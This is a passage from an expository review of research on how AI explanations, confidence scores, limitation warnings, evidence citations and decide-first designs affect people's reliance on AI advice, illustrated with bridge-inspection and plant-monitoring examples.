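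An explanation can also direct people to evidence that supports the prediction. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI highlighted the most positive sentence in a review that it had wrongly classified as positive. The researchers point out that a person could read a highlighted opening sentence and overlook a negative ending. A heatmap over a stain might similarly lead a bridge inspector to look where the colour is brightest, find a dark line and stop looking.

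The car-price experiment is a clearer example of apparent confirmation. Some participants saw two extra AI assessments, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. They followed the overall advice more often when the two agreed. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right. On a bridge, agreement between sonar and camera readings might be better evidence, but only if the AI had made fewer errors in past cases where they agreed.

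People can also read more into an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of simple models. The explanations included the model's structure, a plot of where its predictions change, a counterfactual and a ranking of the inputs by importance. Participants judged one statement about information in the explanation and another about information it did not provide, and rated their confidence in each judgement.

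A counterfactual shows why the second kind of statement is hard. It lists the changes that would alter the prediction but does not rank the inputs by importance. In the bridge example, the crack doubles the predicted risk at every scour depth, but an engineer who reads that the alert would stop if the scour were under 0.25 metres deep might conclude that the crack hardly matters.

When the explanation contained the information, people who understood it were more confident than those who didn't. When the information was missing, people who wrongly thought they had found it were more confident than those who noticed it was missing. People understood the rankings and plots most easily, but also over-interpreted them most often. Xuan and colleagues used faithful explanations, so better faithfulness would not have prevented these mistakes. People rated their confidence in their reading of the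 explanations, and the experiment did not test whether the same mistakes make people accept wrong predictions.

### From confidence to action

Even when confidence tracks accuracy, better decisions may not follow. In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians diagnosed skin conditions, a harder task than the one given to lay participants, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. With a language model's explanations, their confidence better matched whether they were right. But DHInsights reports that the explanations improved their accuracy by 17.7%, compared with 25.8% for the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

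Such confidence may still be useful outside an experiment. A physician who is rightly unsure can order a test or ask a specialist, and the bridge engineer can send divers down. An experiment that allows only a final answer doesn't let people act on their doubts, so it may miss some of the benefit.

In the nurse-scheduling experiment, people who were more confident in their own decisions tended to accept fewer of the AI's suggestions, with or without explanations. A rise in user confidence therefore does not necessarily mean greater acceptance of the AI.

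Trust in the AI tends to make people's reliance on it less well calibrated. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations that included a conversational assistant and found that people's trust, sense of understanding and opinion of how useful the explanations were partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. People who actually knew which inputs mattered made more accurate decisions and accepted correct advice more often, although they also gave up more of their own correct answers. Scores on a quiz about the explanation may therefore predict future decisions better than ratings of how clear it seemed.

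### When accepting more is an improvement

A general rise in confidence in AI advice can help people who accept it too rarely. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Experienced engineers who have seen many false alarms may also dismiss a real alert.

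Participants in the car-price experiment also rejected the AI's predictions too often. They overruled it in 30.5% of cases, and it was right in about two-thirds of those. Even the best group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time. Participants would have done better by accepting every prediction, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

That group saw both the separate assessments and explanations. It was right 5.1 percentage points more often than the group that saw only the overall advice, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). By the accuracy formula, about 4.6 of those points come from accepting more advice and only 0.5 from a slightly higher D. Car buyers would still benefit from the higher accuracy, even though the participants had barely become better at judging the AI.

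For every 100 cars, the better-informed group accepted 7.2 more right recommendations and 2.0 more wrong ones. This trade-off is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

When an AI predicts whether a bridge is safe, an explanation that makes engineers take every alert more seriously may be worth having, because rejecting a true alert could kill people. But showing the same explanation with all-clears could be dangerous, because accepting a false one could also kill people.

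### When checking costs less than doing the work

The case for explanations is stronger when they help people catch mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, many will accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

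They tested this in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, the mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit, while the others also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

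Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance on the AI in the small and medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium ones. In the large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the route, and they also seemed to make more accurate decisions. Checking a highlighted route for walls takes much less effort than solving a maze of 2,500 squares.

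Two more studies varied how hard the explanations were to check. One explanation gave the route in words, such as "left, up, right, up", which people had to follow square by square. Another coloured the part of the route after the wall blue, which made the mistake more obvious. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check. In another study, it also fell when people could earn more for a right answer. An engineer responsible for a bridge has a much stronger reason to check than someone earning a small bonus, but an operator facing an alarm every few seconds may not have time to check.

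The mazes were an ideal case because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake and no right suggestion did. The second factor in the formula for D was therefore 1, and improving decisions depended only on getting people to look. Explanations of real predictions are seldom so revealing, since a heatmap can highlight a harmless stain as clearly as a crack. But some come close, such as "scour: 2 metres", which the engineer can check against a recent report from divers in a minute, whereas calculating the flood risk from scratch could take days.

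Doctors can also benefit from explanations they can check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for explaining a language model's diagnoses to physicians, including radiologists. Physicians were 7.2% more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard output, which had no explanation (p = 0.040), and 9.7% more accurate than with a differential diagnosis, which lists the possible conditions (p = 0.004). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

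This result is hard to reconcile with the *Nature Medicine* study, in which a language model's explanations gave physicians no clear advantage over the prediction alone. However, the tasks and explanations differed, and step-by-step reasoning may give an expert more claims to check. A radiologist who recognizes a false step has reason to doubt the conclusion, but a general description of the image may be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong.

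### The average effect across experiments

In Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles. It measures the accuracy of people's decisions in tasks with a right and a wrong answer, so it provides no pooled figure for confidence or reliance. Effects are in standard deviations, which express a difference relative to how much people vary:

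| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's predictions. In the car-price experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would mean about one more correct decision in every 100.

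The true effect of adding explanations may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from selective reporting or unclear random assignment. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, and this last effect could be due to chance. Leaving out only the studies at high risk of bias reduced the pooled effect to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

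The average effect can be near zero even if explanations help on some tasks and harm on others. Haag found moderate variation between results, but most of it came from five outliers, and removing them left the pooled effect almost unchanged at 0.10. Large benefits like those on the hardest mazes therefore seem uncommon in the experiments so far.

In the meta-analysis, feature attributions had an effect on accuracy of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The categories describe what an explanation contains, so they do not show whether visual explanations work better than written ones. Because the meta-analysis pools accuracy, even its small positive effect could come from people simply accepting more of the AI's advice.

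## Design choices that help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

Explanations alone have improved people's decisions so little that researchers have tried adding to them or changing when people see them. The engineer with the bridge alert could also see an estimate of how likely the alert is to be right, read about the model's known weaknesses or look up the evidence it used. Or the system could hide its prediction until the engineer has assessed the bridge. Like pairing text with a heatmap and making predictions easier to check, these measures are meant to help people notice when the AI is wrong.

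### Calibrated model confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the predictions made with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. This invented AI is perfectly calibrated and gets 80 of 100 predictions right:

| Model confidence | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 |

To be useful, confidence scores must be well calibrated and also tend to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 predictions are wrong, and 15 of those errors are among the 50 predictions with 70% confidence. An engineer who has time to check only half of the predictions should check those 50, but shouldn't reject them all unchecked, because 35 are right. An AI that gave every prediction 80% confidence would be just as well calibrated, but its scores would not help the engineer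 choose which ones to check.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people use an AI's stated confidence. Their 184 participants worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true.

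Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels. Converting the published odds into percentages shows how people used the labels:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: people corrected a wrong first answer | 65% | 14% |
| AI wrong: people gave up a right first answer | 32% | 12% |

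A high label made people more willing to change their answer whether or not the AI was right. After a low label, they seldom changed it, even when they should have. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, because each puzzle had the same label for every participant.

The 20-point gain probably overstates what calibrated scores can do. Fregosi and colleagues used calibrated labels that nearly revealed whether the answer was right, which no real model can do in every case. The AI in the first table is perfectly calibrated, but they would call the five wrong predictions it made with 90% confidence miscalibrated.

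Participants also rated the advice as more useful when the AI sounded more confident. On a four-point scale, the average rating was 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low, a much larger gap than the difference between calibrated and miscalibrated labels (2.21 and 2.09). A developer who relied on these ratings would be tempted to make the AI sound more confident than it should.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people in their loan experiment and a similar one on job applications. When the AI was right, its confidence affected people's accuracy more than the type of explanation did. High AI confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83. For people who saw rules instead of feature attributions, the chance of a correct decision rose from about 49% to 73%.

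That part of the analysis left out wrong predictions, so it shows that people follow a confident AI but not that the AI's confidence helps them judge whether it is right. In the original loan experiment, most participants also followed a confident recommendation that was wrong.

An AI's expressed confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, users' confidence averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 with or without explanations. Users were more confident when the AI expressed more confidence, and this effect was about four times as large as the effect of the AI being right.

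People can learn to correct for badly calibrated scores if they quickly find out when the AI is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on its confidence score, and were told the answer after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with undistorted scores. Learning was harder when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of that group failed to adapt.

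A bridge engineer won't get 50 answers in a row and may never learn whether a particular alert was right, so the developer needs to check the scores against past cases before engineers start using them.

### Stating the model's limits

Warnings about a model's weaknesses are meant to stop people from expecting too much of it. Ventura and colleagues gave five groups of participants different information about an AI before they assessed skin lesions. One group received basic information without examples. Three others saw examples of high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

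Ventura and colleagues then measured how closely people's ratings matched the AI's actual performance. The warning made a difference mainly when compared with the group that saw no examples. It affected ratings of individual cases but not answers to the general trust questionnaire. Even for individual cases, the difference was significant in only seven of 12 analyses, and Ventura and colleagues call it inconsistent.

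The set of 15 lesions a person saw accounted for about a third of the variation in how well ratings matched performance, while the information given beforehand added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but part of the effect may occur even if they didn't. If everyone rated every prediction 70 out of 100, those who happened to see an AI with 70% accuracy would appear well calibrated and the others would not.

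Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants had little chance to learn, because they never found out which predictions were right. They also did not accept or reject any predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would reduce over-reliance.

The warning appeared only once, before the task, and did not identify which lesions it applied to. A bridge system could place a more specific warning beside the affected photograph, such as "This deck has white salt deposits, which the software often mistakes for cracks." An engineer would then know when to be careful, although this still needs testing.

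### Citing specific evidence

An explanation can also cite the evidence for a prediction so people can look it up. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one type of round, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer.

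For one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and it correctly answered nitrogen. One AI made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept nitrogen as its answer.

Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the two AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Someone who always knew which AI to pick would have been right 77.6% of the time. The teams and AIs together therefore did better than either alone, which has not happened in most experiments on AI advice.

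Gor and colleagues found that when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to switch appropriately from a wrong answer. They did not assign explanations at random, so this correlation may simply reflect that the AIs that cited clues were better at answering.

They also examined 57 explanation features to see which predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that people would choose it. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. People were also drawn to explanations with quotations or wording similar to the question's, but these were not among the best signs of a right answer, so a citation may persuade people who never check it.

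In the bridge example, "sonar reading of 2 metres at 14:10 on Tuesday" is more useful than "severe erosion" because the engineer can look up the reading and compare it with the divers' report. A language model could generate a false citation as easily as it generated the false claim about a growing crack, so the software should link each claim to an actual record and leave out any claim that has no matching record.

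When teams in the tournament chose an answer because of the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The AIs came from different developers, so 93% confidence from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. A plant that buys alarm systems from several suppliers could have the same problem.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see the AI's answer straight away may not think the case through. A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, interrupts a quick decision so that people stop to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea from medicine to AI advice.

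The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer on their own, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

Taken together, the three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, people with a high need for cognition, meaning they are more motivated to do effortful thinking, benefited more.

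Asking people to decide first has worked less well in later experiments. In the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 146 participants predicted each student's outcome before seeing the AI's prediction, and 152 saw it immediately. Deciding first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction by about 1.6. However, only four of the AI's 15 predictions were wrong, so this result depends on a few cases.

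Having thought about a case seemed to make people more open to the AI's suggestion. Spillner and colleagues had expected people who didn't care much about the task to stick to their first answers. People who decided before seeing the AI's prediction were right 67% of the time at that point. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as the AI's.

Reported trust was a poor guide to these effects. Its correlation with how often people agreed with the AI was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Average trust was higher with explanations than without among people who decided before seeing the AI's prediction (3.34 vs. 3.20 out of 5), but lower among those who saw the prediction at once (3.09 vs. 3.25). A developer who tests an explanation with one order of steps can't assume it will have the same effect with the other.

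In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They had learned that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

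Deciding first did not improve performance overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The images accompanying those recordings also came from different patients, so the AI's errors may not have been the only source of confusion.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% noticed it when asked about changes. Among those who decided first, accuracy without the AI's help stayed about the same, but confidence in their first answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

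Other forcing designs have also had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three of these designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder approach that shows people only part of an explanation and makes them work out the rest. This reduced over-reliance on AI in two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and the other with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

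### Confidence scores and prompts to think

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared several of these additions in an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. Each kind of support was given to 18 people.

People who saw only the AI's suggestion were poor at judging whether it was right. They corrected 42% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and gave up 46% of their right first answers when it was wrong.

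| Added support | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's confidence | Improved (p = 0.004) |
| Chart of the AI's and the person's past performance | Unclear (p = 0.092) |
| Reflective questions from the AI | No clear change (p = 0.302) |
| Person rates their own and the AI's confidence | No clear change (p = 0.674) |
| Text explanation | Conflicting reports |
| Visual explanation | Conflicting reports |

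Chen and colleagues credit text explanations with the improvement in one part of the paper and visual explanations in another, so readers can't tell from the experiment which format works better. The results for showing the AI's confidence and for prompting people to think are consistent throughout. But the group that saw the AI's confidence also saw an estimate of their own confidence, which may have contributed to the improvement.

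People who had to rate confidence or answer reflective questions reported less trust and comfort than people who read text explanations. These prompts did not clearly make decisions more accurate, so the lower trust may not have been worthwhile. With only 18 people per group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

### Why the results conflict

Thinking harder about an explanation helps only if the explanation contains something that could reveal a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could compare the list with the photograph and notice an error. Spillner and colleagues always showed the three facts about a student that best supported the prediction, even when it was wrong, so someone who studied them carefully would mostly have found reasons to agree. This may be why deciding first reduced over-reliance in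 the first experiment and increased it in the second, but testing this would require varying both the order and the explanation in one experiment.

The best kind of support also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people either visual puzzles or verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. In both tasks, the AI was right 60% of the time. When it was wrong, people found the right answer this often:

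| | With a language model's explanation | With probabilities for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Verbal questions | 47.5% | 35.0% |

The differences between types of support were statistically significant only for the verbal questions. On those, people who saw the language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the prediction. In a separate experiment with 27 people solving visual puzzles, adding an explanation to the prediction raised their confidence in their answers from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but left their accuracy at about 49%.

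The contrast between the verbal and visual tasks could arise because readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of a question more easily than they can check a sentence about shapes against a picture. The explanations may also have differed in quality, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the visual puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the verbal questions. Text does not automatically help with a verbal task, as expert-written explanations of the verbal questions led to only 55.5% accuracy.

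Whether rules or feature attributions lead to more over-reliance may depend on a person's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, Cau and Spano found that people with a low need for cognition over-relied on it about 28% of the time with rules and 11% with attributions. For people with a high need for cognition, the rates were about 17% with rules and 24% with attributions. This pattern needs confirmation because it comes from only 133 decisions (p = 0.041), but it is a reason not to assume that people who enjoy thinking will always use an explanation well.

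### Choices for inspection and live monitoring

A bridge inspector usually has time to look up evidence, so it makes sense for alerts to link to sensor readings, photographs and earlier reports. Warnings about the model's limits could appear beside the cases they affect. Calibrated confidence scores could help the inspector decide which predictions to check first.

Asking for a first decision on every photograph would take more time and might increase over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest doing this only when the model's confidence is low. This would focus the extra effort on the predictions most likely to be wrong, but it would miss errors made with high confidence. Schlicker and colleagues think an independent first assessment could also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, and it may do the same for inspectors.

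Adding compulsory steps to frequent alarms in live monitoring could worsen people's responses. *Who Does What?* cites research linking such steps, known as cognitive forcing, to more over-reliance and to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding properly because they receive too many alerts. A confidence score is quicker to read, but it must be calibrated for conditions in the plant.

In the earlier plant example, only 9 of the 109 alarms were real, so a calibrated system would show about 8% confidence when it raised an alarm. If the developer had calibrated the system on test data with equal numbers of faults and normal checks, it would show about 99%, because it flags 90% of faults and only 1% of normal checks. The system would detect faults just as well either way, but an operator who believed the higher figure might shut down the plant for almost every false alarm.

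Calibration can also worsen as sensors age or the process changes. Since few of the physicians noticed an AI failing completely, a plant shouldn't rely on its operators to notice a gradual decline. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility by using software that tracks an AI's performance over time. In a plant, engineers away from the control room could compare recent alarms with the faults that maintenance crews found, and recalibrate the scores when they no longer match.
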